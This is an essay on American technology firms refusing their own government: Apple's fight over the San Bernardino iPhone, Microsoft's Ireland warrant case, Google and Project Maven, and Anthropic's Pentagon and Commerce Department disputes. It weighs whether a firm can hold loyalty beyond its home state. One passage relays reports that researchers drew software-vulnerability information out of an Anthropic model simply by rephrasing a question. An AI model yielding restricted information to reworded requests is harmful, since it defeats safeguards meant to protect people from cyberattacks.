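# When technology firms refuse their own governments, and what it says about loyalty beyond the state

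## What is being tested when a firm refuses its own government?

Private companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and each operates under the law of a particular country. Several have also promised to develop the technology for the benefit of all people. A company can usually keep that promise and obey the law, but difficulty arises when its government wants something that would harm or abandon people the company has promised to serve.

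There is a good public record of four cases in which American technology firms refused their own government. In February 2016 Apple opposed a court order to write software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone recovered after a terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California. Until the case ended in 2018, Microsoft fought a December 2013 US warrant for a customer's emails that it stored in Ireland. Google told its staff in June 2018 that it would not renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use them without limits on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. (The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which since September 2025 also calls itself the Department of War.) Much of what outsiders know about these disputes comes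 from the parties' own letters and court filings, so it matters which party wrote each account.

### A promise to everyone, under the law of one state

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, put the promise in nearly legal terms in its 2018 Charter: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must put another party's interests ahead of their own. In April 2026 the company's chief executive, Altman (2026), restated the mission in *Our principles* without that sentence, though Euronews (2026) found the aim of benefiting "all of humanity" in both texts. Altman added that key decisions about AI should come from democratic processes and not from AI labs alone. He did not specify whose democratic processes, so an order from one country's elected government might honour the principle or break it, depending on who is supposed to have a vote.

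Anthropic makes a similar promise in *Making AI systems you can rely on*, which states the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity" and lists "Act for the global good" first among its values. The purpose is also in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, because the company is a public benefit corporation. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, this status gives the board "legal latitude" to weigh the company's public purpose against shareholders' profits. The directors therefore have some freedom from their investors, but the status gives them no comparable freedom from the government.

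A *steward* is a body that controls advanced AI and claims to do so for the benefit of all people. OpenAI and Anthropic are candidates for the role by their own descriptions. A firm's *home state* is the state whose law governs it and which can punish its officers and seize its assets. The home state can also tax or fine the firm, bar it from public contracts, or forbid it to serve certain customers.

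The United States used the last of these powers on Anthropic in June 2026. The Commerce Department told the company to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for any foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut both models off for all customers, including Americans, in the same week that it had released Fable widely. AP's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) reports that the company disagreed with the directive but obeyed it. The government cited national security. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, relays media reports that Amazon researchers had drawn information about software vulnerabilities out of Fable just by rephrasing a question, and had taken the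 finding to the White House. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor. Whoever was right about the danger, Anthropic stopped serving customers abroad because one government department told it to, despite its stated duty to the whole world.

Seizure would go further. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution lets the government take private property, including company shares, if it pays "just compensation". Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, gives the example of an imaginary company with 100 million shares worth $2 each. Taking the whole company would cost about $200 million, but 51% of the shares, at $102 million, would be enough to appoint the board and run the firm. Anthropic's structure separates control from value much more sharply. As it prepared to sell shares to the public in autumn 2026, it planned one special share that would let its Long-Term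 Benefit Trust appoint a majority of the board, and another that would give a company belonging to the founders 50.1% of the voting power. Neither share carries a claim on the company's economic value. Porcaro argues that a government could take just those two shares, perhaps for far less than the $1.4 trillion at which Anthropic then hoped to list.

He presents this as a possibility, and he concedes that the approach would be novel and that a court might be sceptical. Shareholders could argue that a president needs approval from Congress first. But if the argument holds, would-be stewards who concentrate control in a few trusted hands, so that investors cannot turn the company from its mission, may also make it cheaper for the home state to take that control.

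### Independent loyalty

A refusal might reveal *independent loyalty*, meaning a firm's willingness to stand by people whom its home state does not represent, or is acting against, even when doing so harms the firm. These people include foreigners, as well as citizens whose own government acts against them, for instance by spying on them unlawfully.

The definition excludes a firm that holds out for a better price, because that firm is loyal only to its owners. It also excludes a firm that protects foreign users when doing so is free or profitable. Such a firm may be sincere, but outsiders cannot tell its sincerity from convenience. Even a costly refusal can have a commercial motive, so when a refusal appears to fit the definition, the firm's motive still needs to be investigated.

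### Orders and offers

Governments get help from firms either by ordering it or by buying it. *Compelled assistance* is help that a government orders a firm to give under legal penalty. The FBI's demand on Apple and the warrant served on Microsoft were both of this kind. In Apple's case, the FBI relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders they need to carry out their other powers. A company that defies a court order risks punishment for contempt.

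When a government wants to buy from a firm, the firm may refuse the proposed terms, and it normally loses only the sale. Google worked on Maven under a contract, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began as a contract negotiation. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a ruling by the federal trial court for the Northern District of California, recounts that negotiation. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move off Claude if it preferred another supplier.

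Until 24 February 2026, either side could have walked away. That day, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it did not, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. This designation is a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security systems, and it shuts the supplier out of certain government procurement. He warned that the Pentagon might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

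That Act dates from the Korean War. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that its main compulsion section, then in force through September 2026, let the president require a firm to fill government orders first for things it already sold, a power agencies use routinely. The section also let the president make a firm accept new contracts and allocate its goods and services on conditions the president chose, but this broader power is largely untested. Non-compliance carried criminal penalties. Rozenshtein, a law professor who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, thought the broad allocation language arguably favoured the government if it wanted only the same model without the contractual limits. He added that Hegseth did not need to win in court, because a credible threat might be enough to change the firm's behaviour.

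An offer can become something close to an order while the parties are still negotiating, and judges have disagreed about whether the Pentagon's offer to Anthropic did. The trial court accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers, but held in August 2026 that the government had gone well beyond that and had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled two to one for the government on an exclusion under a separate statute. The majority concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, and that the Pentagon had good grounds to doubt that Claude would perform as needed in military operations. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C.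 Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, was still weighing its chances on 20 November.

### Four ways of refusing

People use "refuse" for at least four kinds of conduct, which carry very different risks.

A firm can legally decline to sell, and sellers do so every day for ordinary reasons. Anthropic did this when it turned down the Pentagon's terms.

A firm may challenge an order in court, as Apple and Microsoft did. It refuses the officials who want its help but leaves the final decision to a judge. In *A Message to Our Customers* (2016), Apple declared "the deepest respect for American democracy" while opposing the FBI. This was consistent because contesting an order is a legal right. Some firms even comply with an order while they contest it. Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to do this if it received a formal Defense Production Act order, complying under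 protest and then asking a court to block the order within days. Anthropic did later go to court, but to challenge the penalties for its refusal rather than an order to supply Claude.

A firm may withdraw from work it has already accepted, as Google did with Maven by letting the contract run out. Withdrawal can hurt a government more than an initial refusal, because officials may have built plans around the supplier. But a firm that completes its contract and declines another is acting within the law.

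Lastly, a firm may disobey a final order, which the courts have upheld and the firm can no longer appeal. Its officers would then face punishment, and the firm would be claiming a duty that overrides the law of its home state. None of the four firms did this in these disputes, so the cases show how firms behave while the law still lets them refuse. A steward that took a duty to humanity literally might one day have to decide what to do when it could no longer refuse legally.

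### Four questions to put to each case

The same four questions can be put to all of these disputes, and to any later one.

1. What did the government demand, and under what power? It helps to ask whether the firm already had the thing in question. Apple had handed over the data in its possession and lent engineers to advise the FBI. What it would not do was write a new version of the iPhone's operating system with security features removed. Rozenshtein draws a similar line for Anthropic. Supplying the existing model on new contract terms is a smaller demand than retraining the model to strip out its safety restrictions, and the government's legal footing is weaker for the larger one.

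2. Whom did the refusal protect? Apple wrote that the FBI's tool could end up unlocking any iPhone, so its refusal would have protected owners everywhere, although the letter dwells on "tens of millions of American citizens". One of Anthropic's two limits covered only Americans, and its terms for the Pentagon already allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. The limit on autonomous weapons could shield people of any nationality, but Amodei defended it largely on the ground that Claude was not yet reliable enough for the task. A firm can take a real risk for its fellow citizens and leave outsiders none the wiser about what it would risk for foreigners.

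3. What did it cost the firm? The contract at stake may be a poor guide. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, whereas the government's response extended to a ban on defence contractors doing any business with the company. The prospectus for its share sale warned of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, and of customers delaying or forgoing purchases, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports. Companies write such warnings to cover what might happen, so they are weak evidence of money actually lost.

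4. Did the state get what it wanted anyway? *Substitution* means that the government obtains what one firm refused from another supplier or by another method. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from. By mid-June 2026 his department claimed to have moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to Roytburg. Where substitution is easy, a refusal may keep the firm's own hands clean without protecting anyone. It may still slow the government down, or bring the matter to the notice of courts and legislators.

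### Why the evidence is indirect

These disputes concerned one phone, one customer's emails, and particular military contracts, none of which is comparable to what a steward would hold. A state that believed an AI system would decide its security for decades would have far more reason to press, and it might have no other supplier. A firm that refused to give way over a phone might give in under that pressure. Conversely, people who make a small concession to keep a customer might refuse to make a very large one.

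The record is also selective. These refusals can be studied because the firms made them in public, and a company that quietly gives in to a secret demand leaves no public case to count. The public cases involve only firms that could hope to persuade a judge. In June 2026, Anthropic obeyed an order it disagreed with, at the expense of foreign users among others. But no court had upheld that order, and a single episode cannot show what the company would do over something it considered catastrophic.

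Even with better records, this kind of loyalty would depend on the people who run a firm, and a home state that can replace those people does not have to persuade them. If Porcaro is right about the two controlling shares, a steward's directors could refuse every improper demand and still lose control of the AI to the government they had refused.

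## What did Apple refuse the FBI, and what followed?

On 2 December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife, Tashfeen Malik, shot dead 14 people at a gathering of Farook's co-workers in San Bernardino. Both died in a shoot-out with police later that day. The FBI seized Farook's work phone, an iPhone 5c, under a search warrant. The county health department owned the phone and agreed to the search. Neither the FBI nor the county had the passcode.

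### Why the FBI could not guess the passcode

An iPhone 5c encrypts its files using the owner's passcode and a long secret number that the factory fuses into each phone. Copying the files to a faster computer does not help, because the number stays in the hardware and every guess has to go through the phone itself. Trying every four-digit passcode would still have been manageable, since there are only 10,000, but Apple had also made guessing slow and risky. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Ex Parte Application for Order Compelling Apple Inc. to Assist Agents* (2016) explains that after ten wrong passcodes the phone could permanently destroy the material needed to decrypt its files. Nobody could tell from the outside whether this optional setting was on, but the county had issued the phone with it on, and the latest backup showed it still on. Wrong guesses also brought growing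 delays, up to an hour after the ninth, and someone had to type each guess by hand.

On 16 February 2016 Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym granted the application without first hearing from Apple, which is usual for such requests. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016) required the company to disable the erase function, let the FBI submit its own passcode guesses electronically, and remove any delay that software added between guesses.

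The order suggested that Apple comply by using a special software file. The phone would load the file into temporary memory, leaving Farook's data and the installed operating system unchanged. Apple would write the phone's unique identifier into the file so that it would run only on that phone. Apple could keep the phone on its own premises while the FBI submitted passcode guesses remotely. It could also propose another method, and it had five business days to object if it found the work unreasonably burdensome.

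The FBI needed Apple's digital signature, a code that a phone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. When an iPhone 5c starts up, its processor checks the software for this signature and will not run software without it. Farook's phone would therefore have rejected software the FBI had written itself.

In a footnote to its *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (2016), the U.S. Department of Justice said it had not demanded Apple's source code and signing key because it thought Apple would like that even less. It offered this as an alternative if Apple preferred, and cited an appeals court that had upheld penalties against a firm for failing to comply with an order that included surrendering an encryption key. Apple's signing key would have given the government far more than one unlocked phone, since whoever holds it can make iPhones accept new software.

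### What Apple had already handed over

Apple gave the FBI data that included the phone's backups from iCloud, its online storage service. The last backup dated from 19 October 2015, about six weeks before the attack, and investigators wanted the data from the missing weeks. Apple suggested connecting the phone to a network it had used before, so that it might back up again. Apple's chief executive wrote in *Thank you for your support* (Cook, 2016) that this could not work because someone had changed the account password while the phone was in FBI custody. The U.S. Department of Justice defended the change as a quick way to reach the existing backups. It added that a new backup would have failed anyway, because agents had found the phone switched off, and an iPhone that has been off will not back up until someone enters the passcode.

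Apple had previously extracted data for investigators from iPhones running older software, which it could do without the passcode. It had done so under court orders at least 70 times. With iOS 8, released in 2014, Apple redesigned the encryption so that this method no longer worked. The 2016 order therefore required Apple to build a way around protections it had recently and deliberately strengthened.

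### The argument over the All Writs Act

No statute specifically required a phone maker to do this work, so the government fell back on the All Writs Act. As now worded, the Act requires a court's orders to be "necessary or appropriate" to its jurisdiction and "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". The leading case is *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977). There the Supreme Court upheld an order making a telephone company help the FBI install pen registers, devices that record the numbers dialled from a line. Judges have drawn three factors from it:

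- how far removed the company is from the matter under investigation;
- whether the order would place an unreasonable burden on it;
- whether its help is necessary.

Prosecutors thought all three factors favoured them. Apple had made the phone and still controlled which software could run on it. Apple estimated that the job would take six to ten of its 100,000 employees two to four weeks, and the government would pay reasonable costs. Only Apple could sign the file. The prosecutors also had a precedent in *Mountain Bell*, a 1980 case in which the appeals court whose rulings bind federal judges in California upheld an order requiring a telephone company to program its computers to trace calls.

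Apple asked Pym to cancel the order. Its motion, which Pixel Envy's *Motion to Vacate* quotes at length, argued that Congress had never authorised judges to make innocent third parties decrypt things for the FBI. Apple cited the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA), in which Congress set out what help communications companies owe investigators and limited their duty to decrypt. Apple said Congress had chosen those limits and judges could not use a general statute from 1789 to override them.

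Apple also objected on constitutional grounds, according to TechRadar's *Apple goes on the offensive against US authorities in iPhone case*. It claimed that an order to write code compelled it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and that the demand was arbitrary and so violated its Fifth Amendment right to due process. Apple also warned that if a court could order this software, another could later order it to turn on a phone's microphone or camera. Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Twitter and Yahoo were among the firms that filed briefs supporting Apple, according to a case summary by Choi (2017).

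The government answered these points on 10 March. It argued that CALEA requires telecommunications carriers to prepare their networks for live interception but does not limit a court's power over data stored on a phone. It also argued that the absence of a law from Congress on the subject proved nothing. On speech, it replied that witnesses can be compelled to testify and that only Apple would ever see the code. The prosecutors ended by addressing who should decide: "The rule of law does not repose that power in a single corporation."

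Apple and the government were partly talking about different dangers. Apple's public letter had compared the software to a master key for hundreds of millions of locks. The government had a good technical answer. The software would contain one phone's identifier, and changing the identifier would invalidate Apple's signature, so a thief would have gained little by stealing the software. Apple was also already guarding the signing key, which was far more valuable.

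But Apple had a stronger argument that such requests would be repeated. Cook told the public that police wanted hundreds of other iPhones opened, and about a dozen disputes over Apple's help were already before federal courts. If a court made Apple write and sign such a file once, prosecutors could cite the ruling the next time, and Apple would have to sign software against its own customers routinely. The government replied that each court would decide on the facts of its own case. It also said, with some justification, that years of voluntary compliance had not stopped Apple from objecting now.

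Apple also worried that foreign governments would make the same demand. Prosecutors countered that such pressure came from Apple's choice to do business abroad, and listed accommodations the company had reportedly made in China.

### Brooklyn and Boston

On 29 February, while Pym waited to hear the San Bernardino case, another magistrate judge ruled for Apple on the same statute. *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc* (Orenstein, 2016) concerned the iPhone of Jun Feng, who had pleaded guilty in a methamphetamine case in Brooklyn. The facts were easier for the government than in San Bernardino because Feng's phone ran iOS 7, which Apple could open with its existing method. Apple had supplied the technical wording for the order and at first contested only practical matters. Orenstein asked it to address whether the order would be lawful.

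He decided that it would not. In his reading, the Act lets courts fill gaps Congress failed to foresee, but not grant a power Congress has considered and declined to adopt. Otherwise, the executive could get from a judge what it had failed to get from the legislature.

Orenstein would have refused even if the Act had applied, because he thought all three *New York Telephone* factors favoured Apple. The company had done nothing to obstruct the investigation. The burden on it included doing work it found offensive, as well as the staff time. To test the government's position, he had asked whether the Act could force a drug maker with a conscientious objection to supply drugs for executions. Prosecutors would say only that it would depend on the facts. They had also suggested that Apple could hardly complain about being seen to help, since it had enjoyed the benefits of being an American company.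 Orenstein replied that one could use the same argument against any citizen's dissent.

He also doubted that the government needed Apple's help. In another Brooklyn case, in 2015, it had told a court that Homeland Security technicians could get past an iPhone's passcode. He thought the government's statements on this had become too inconsistent to rely on.

The ruling did not bind Pym, and the government asked a higher judge to review it. In California, prosecutors complained that Orenstein had not mentioned *Mountain Bell*, though he had cited it in a footnote as a straightforward application of *New York Telephone* to another telephone company. Other judges saw the Act differently. In Boston that February, Magistrate Judge Marianne Bowler ordered Apple to help examine an alleged gang member's iPhone, as Fortune's *Apple Ordered to Help Unlock iPhone In Yet Another Case* (2016) reports,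 although she asked Apple only to extract data "to the extent possible". The Brooklyn dispute ended in April, when someone gave investigators Feng's passcode and the government dropped its request.

### How the FBI got in

Pym was due to hear the San Bernardino case on 22 March. The day before, prosecutors told her that an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way into the phone. On 28 March they reported that it had worked.

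The best account of those weeks is the U.S. Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements Concerning its Capabilities* (2018). The inquiry began after Amy Hess, who had been the FBI's senior technology official, raised a concern that some of her staff had known a way into the phone and had kept quiet while she and the FBI's director, James Comey, told Congress there was none.

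Within the FBI's technology division, the Cryptographic and Electronic Analysis Unit, which mainly handled criminal evidence, led the search for a solution. The division's Remote Operations Unit broke into computers and devices, but its chief believed that long-standing policy kept its classified techniques out of criminal cases. He told investigators that nobody had asked for his unit's help before a managers' meeting on 11 February, five days before the government went to court. He then called his contractors and found that one had almost 90 percent of a solution for that model of phone, so he asked it to prioritize the remaining work. The contractor came forward on 16 March and demonstrated the method to FBI leaders on 20 March.

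The head of the cryptographic unit asked his colleague, "Why did you do that for?", and admitted to investigators that he was frustrated because the case against Apple could no longer go forward. Hess described the phone as the "poster child" for the FBI's wider campaign over encryption, and she had wondered whether the unit head preferred a court victory to a technical fix.

The Inspector General found no evidence that anyone had hidden an existing capability. The FBI could not open the phone when Comey testified on 9 February and 1 March, or when prosecutors first went to court, so neither the testimony nor the filings were false when made. But both relied on the assumption that the FBI had searched everywhere, which it had not. The cryptographic unit's chief believed that his senior engineer had consulted the other unit, but could not say whom the engineer had asked. His unit also had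 not asked its partners to check with their contractors.

The FBI disputes part of this. It told the inquiry that there had been no delay and that the contractor had since said it developed the method on its own initiative. The Inspector General pointed out that the Remote Operations chief had unequivocally testified otherwise, and that two other officials' accounts supported him. Either way, the chief had known about the nearly finished solution, and prosecutors should have heard of it before they decided whether to take Apple to court. One of the three things they had to show was that Apple's help was necessary. If Pym had enforced her order in early March, she would have compelled Apple to build a solution when the FBI was about to buy one.

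The FBI has not officially named the seller, but in 2021 the *Washington Post* identified it as Azimuth Security, a small Australian company. The Los Angeles Times' *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter's iPhone was delayed* puts the price at more than $1 million, while Senator Dianne Feinstein publicly said in 2017 that it was $900,000. The phone contained information only about Farook's work and nothing about the plot. This was of some use to agents, who had wanted to know whether anyone else was involved, but it fell far short of the crucial evidence prosecutors had hoped for.

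### What Apple won

On 29 March Pym (2016), in *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order*, cancelled her order at the government's request and dismissed both sides' motions as moot. She never ruled on Apple's objections, and no higher court took them up. Apple avoided a precedent against it, which had some value, but did not win one in its favour, and the government could try its theory of the All Writs Act again in a better case.

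Apple's refusal also did not protect Farook's data. Within six weeks of the order, the FBI had read the phone by substituting another supplier and method for Apple's help.

Apple did preserve its signing system. It never wrote the software and never signed anything that would weaken a customer's phone. According to the Los Angeles Times, the method the FBI bought stopped working as soon as Apple updated the phones. If courts could order Apple to sign a new file for each version, an update would not have been much of an obstacle to the government. Without such orders, investigators had to find or buy a new flaw every time. That does little to protect the suspect in a major terrorism case, for whom the FBI will pay a million dollars, but it may do a good deal to protect owners whose phones are not worth that much to anyone.

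This protection had drawbacks. The FBI's purchase rewarded a trade in undisclosed security flaws, and in April 2016 the bureau said it could not tell Apple how the method worked because it had not bought the technical details. The protection also hindered ordinary criminal investigations, though how much is unclear. The FBI's next director, Christopher Wray, claimed his agents had failed to get into 7,775 devices in 2017. The bureau later admitted that it had counted many of them more than once, and the *Washington Post* reported that the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000.

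### Pensacola and the backups

Apple and the government had the same dispute again after a Saudi air force trainee killed three sailors at a naval base in Pensacola, Florida, in December 2019. The attorney general, William Barr, publicly accused Apple of giving no substantive help with the gunman's two iPhones. Apple replied that it had answered every request promptly and handed over many gigabytes of data, but it again declined to build a way into the phones. This time the government did not ask a court to compel Apple. The FBI opened the phones itself by May 2020, after about four months of work, and announced that they showed the gunman's links to al-Qaeda. The delay did more harm than in San Bernardino because these phones held important evidence, but the outcome for Apple was much the same.

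A less visible decision about iCloud backups may have affected more people. Apple could read most of these backups, unlike the data on a locked iPhone, and gave them to investigators who had a warrant. In January 2020 Reuters reported that Apple had planned to encrypt the backups so that it could no longer read them, had told the FBI, and had dropped the plan about two years earlier after the bureau objected. The report relied on unnamed current and former officials and employees, and Reuters could not determine exactly why Apple dropped the plan. One former employee thought the company wanted to avoid another public fight. Another possible reason was that customers would lock themselves out of their own data. If the FBI's objections did decide the matter, Apple made a concession that was more useful to the bureau than unlocking one phone, although no court order required it, and did not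 tell its customers.

Apple reversed course in December 2022 and launched Advanced Data Protection in the United States, an option that encrypts iCloud backups with keys stored only on the user's own devices. The FBI said it was deeply concerned but did not stop the launch. Users have to turn the feature on themselves, and Apple can still produce the backups of the many customers who have not done so in answer to a warrant, as it did in San Bernardino before the dispute began.

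It is hard to know how far police can get into a current iPhone, because the companies that sell the tools guard the details and each software update can change the answer. A phone is much easier to break into if its owner has unlocked it since it last started up, and since late 2024 iPhones have restarted themselves after about three days without being unlocked. In February 2025 Apple fixed a flaw that let a person holding a locked iPhone disable its protection against data connections through the charging port, and said that someone might already have used it against particular targets. But the FBI does not always succeed. In January 2026 agents seized an iPhone from Hannah Natanson, a *Washington Post* reporter, during a leak investigation. The government then told a court that its technicians had been unable to extract the data because she had turned on Lockdown Mode, an optional setting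 that restricts many of the phone's functions.

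## What did Microsoft win over emails stored in Ireland?

The FBI wanted Apple to write new software, whereas Microsoft already had the emails the government wanted, and its staff could retrieve them from some of its American offices. Microsoft objected because the emails were stored in Ireland.

On 4 December 2013 James Francis, a federal magistrate judge in New York, found probable cause to believe that someone was using a Microsoft email account for drug trafficking. He issued a warrant for everything in the account since its creation, and the government served it at Microsoft's headquarters in Washington State. Microsoft handed over the information about the account that it kept in the United States. The messages were in a data centre in Dublin, and Microsoft asked Francis to cancel the part of the warrant that covered them.

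The emails were stored in Ireland because of where the customer claimed to live. According to the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Microsoft v. United States* (2016), Microsoft asked new users for their location and, without checking the answer, moved each account to a nearby data centre, partly so that email would load faster. The court record does not establish the customer's nationality or whereabouts, so Microsoft may have been protecting an Irish citizen or an American drug dealer who had selected Ireland when signing up.

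Francis ruled against Microsoft in 2014, and the district's chief judge, Loretta Preska, upheld his decision. Microsoft and prosecutors then agreed that Preska's court should hold the company in contempt, because both sides wanted to be sure that the appeals court could hear the case. A company generally cannot appeal against a refusal to cancel a warrant until a court has held it in contempt.

### Where does a search of emails happen?

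Francis had issued the warrant under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which restricts when email companies may disclose their customers' messages and sets out how the government can obtain them. Congress passed it before the World Wide Web existed, and the Act did not mention data held abroad. American courts presume that a statute applies only within the country unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. The government conceded that the Act did not apply abroad, but argued that the warrant required action only in the United States, where Microsoft would call up the emails on a computer and hand them to American agents.

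Francis accepted this argument. A traditional search warrant lets officers enter a particular place, and he could not have authorised a search of a building in Dublin. A subpoena orders someone to produce documents they control, and American courts have long enforced subpoenas for papers kept overseas. Francis thought a warrant under the 1986 Act combined the two. Investigators must show probable cause, as they would for a search, but the company retrieves the material itself and no officer enters its premises. He concluded that the company must produce whatever material it controls, wherever it is stored.

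In July 2016 three appeals judges unanimously reversed him. Judge Susan Carney, who wrote the main opinion, applied a Supreme Court test based on what a statute focuses on and where the conduct relevant to that focus takes place. The government said the Act focused on disclosure, which would happen in the United States. Carney decided it focused on the privacy of users' messages. In her view, Microsoft would invade that privacy on the government's behalf where it accessed the messages, in Dublin. She found the subpoena cases unhelpful because they concerned companies' own business records, whereas Microsoft was holding someone else's correspondence.

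The third judge, Lynch (2016), agreed with the result but not with much of the reasoning, and denied that the case was about privacy. The government had met the standard of proof needed to force entry into a home. Microsoft did not claim that the evidence was weak, and it accepted that it would have had to produce the same emails if they had been on a server at its headquarters. The customer's protection therefore depended on where a company found it convenient to put its servers, and Microsoft's contract let it move the emails to the United States at any time. As long as they stayed in Ireland, no American warrant could reach them, even if they contained a terrorist plot. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, praised Lynch's opinion and quoted its last line, in which he refused to call the result even "a rational policy outcome". Lynch urged Congress to rewrite the Act.

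Lynch's point limits what Microsoft could claim to have done for its customers. The company had established that the US government could not use a Stored Communications Act warrant to get emails stored in Ireland, but it had not promised to keep them there.

### The treaty with Ireland

Microsoft proposed that prosecutors seek the emails through a treaty the United States and Ireland signed in 2001, which lets each country ask the other for help with criminal investigations, including carrying out searches. Courthouse News reports that prosecutors called this proposal burdensome.

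Ireland filed its own brief with the appeals court in December 2014. It said that foreign courts had to respect its sovereignty whether or not it took part in their proceedings, and it offered to consider a treaty request "as expeditiously as possible". It took much the same position at the Supreme Court, where its brief (Ireland, 2017) supported neither party, but The Irish Times quotes its view that the treaty was the "most appropriate means" of asking for the emails.

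The prosecutors fairly complained that treaty requests can be slow and that the United States had no such treaty with many countries. The complaint was weaker in this case, because Ireland had a treaty with the United States and had offered to act quickly. Ireland's position was about who should authorise the search. If an Irish court had approved it, American investigators would still have received the emails.

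### An evenly split court

The government asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In January 2017 the eight judges eligible to vote split four to four, so the ruling stood. Their opinions in the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Microsoft Corp. v. United States* (2017) set out both sides more sharply than the original decision had.

Judge Dennis Jacobs thought it was futile to look for the location of privacy, which he called "a value or a state of mind". Microsoft could access the emails in the United States by pressing some keys. Judge José Cabranes was more worried about the ruling's consequences. An American criminal could now put his emails beyond a warrant by claiming to live abroad, perhaps in a country that had no treaty with the United States. Some providers split a single account between data centres and kept moving the pieces, and others could not tell where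 particular data was. JD Supra reports Cabranes's concern that investigators might then be unable to assemble anything readable, even if foreign governments cooperated. He also wrote that major providers had already reduced their help to law enforcement because of the ruling.

Carney replied that the Act lets a company voluntarily hand over messages in an emergency that threatens someone's life. Cabranes did not want public safety to depend on the goodwill of internet companies. He remarked that she must think Microsoft was "just an atypically unpatriotic service provider" and that its competitors were more virtuous.

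Carney tested the government's theory with the example of an Irish citizen who opens an account in Ireland with an Irish company that also has a branch in the United States. Even if handing over the emails would break Irish law and American investigators could ask for them under the treaty, a warrant served on the American branch would be a purely domestic matter under the government's theory. Other countries could use the same reasoning to demand Americans' emails from the local offices of American companies. Jacobs admitted this worried him too, but he thought it was a problem for Congress.

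The Supreme Court heard the case on 27 February 2018. The government argued that no search or seizure happened until Microsoft delivered the emails to officers in the United States. Before the hearing, the American Constitution Society (2018) had published an article arguing instead that copying the emails in Ireland on the government's orders was already a seizure. At the hearing, Chief Justice John Roberts worried that a company could store Americans' messages abroad and advertise that their government could not get them. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg asked whether it would be wiser to leave the matter to Congress, which already had a bill before it.

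### The CLOUD Act

Congress passed the bill within a month as part of a large spending law, and President Trump signed it on 23 March. The Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act, requires providers to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control" whether it is inside or outside the United States, which is the outcome the government had sought in court.

The Act also gives a provider 14 days to ask a court to cancel or modify an order, but only if it reasonably believes that the customer is not American and does not live in the United States, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying" foreign government. The court then weighs the interests of both governments, the provider's ties to the United States, the importance of the evidence and whether there is a less damaging way to get it, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters: Rubio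 Memo Tells Diplomats To Challenge Foreign CLOUD Act Objections* (2026).

A foreign government qualifies only if it has made a data-sharing agreement with the United States under the Act and gives providers a similar chance to object. In March 2018 no country had made such an agreement, so Microsoft could not have used the procedure for the emails in Dublin. A provider caught between American law and the law of a country without an agreement can still ask a judge to consider the conflict under older principles, but American courts had often ordered companies to produce foreign records despite such conflicts.

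The agreements also help foreign police, who also had to rely on treaties because American law otherwise forbids companies to give them the contents of messages directly. Under an agreement, a partner country can send orders for evidence of serious crime straight to an American company, provided the orders do not target Americans or people in the United States. The attorney general must first certify that the country adequately protects privacy and civil liberties, and Congress has time to object. The first agreement, with the United Kingdom, took effect in October 2022, and one with Australia followed in January 2024.

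Microsoft supported the bill. In February 2018, weeks before the Supreme Court hearing, it joined Apple, Facebook, Google and Oath (then the owner of Yahoo) in a letter praising the bill to its Senate sponsors. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called it "a good compromise" in March. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had backed Microsoft in the appeals court, opposed the bill. They objected especially to letting foreign police get messages from American companies without an American judge reviewing each request.

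Once the Act was in force, the government obtained a new warrant for the same information, and both sides agreed that it replaced the old one. On 17 April the US Supreme Court declared the case moot (*United States v. Microsoft Corp*, 2018). *Justices officially declare Microsoft email case moot* (Howe, 2018) notes that this surprised nobody. The justices set aside the 2016 ruling in Microsoft's favour and told the lower courts to set aside the contempt finding and the decision against the company. Like Apple's case, Microsoft's ended without a precedent for or against the company.

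### Defeat or compromise?

Microsoft lost on the question it had taken to court. It delayed the investigators for more than four years, but after that it could no longer argue that the emails were in the wrong country. The FBI had bypassed Apple by paying another supplier, whereas Microsoft's opponents got Congress to change the law and then went back to Microsoft.

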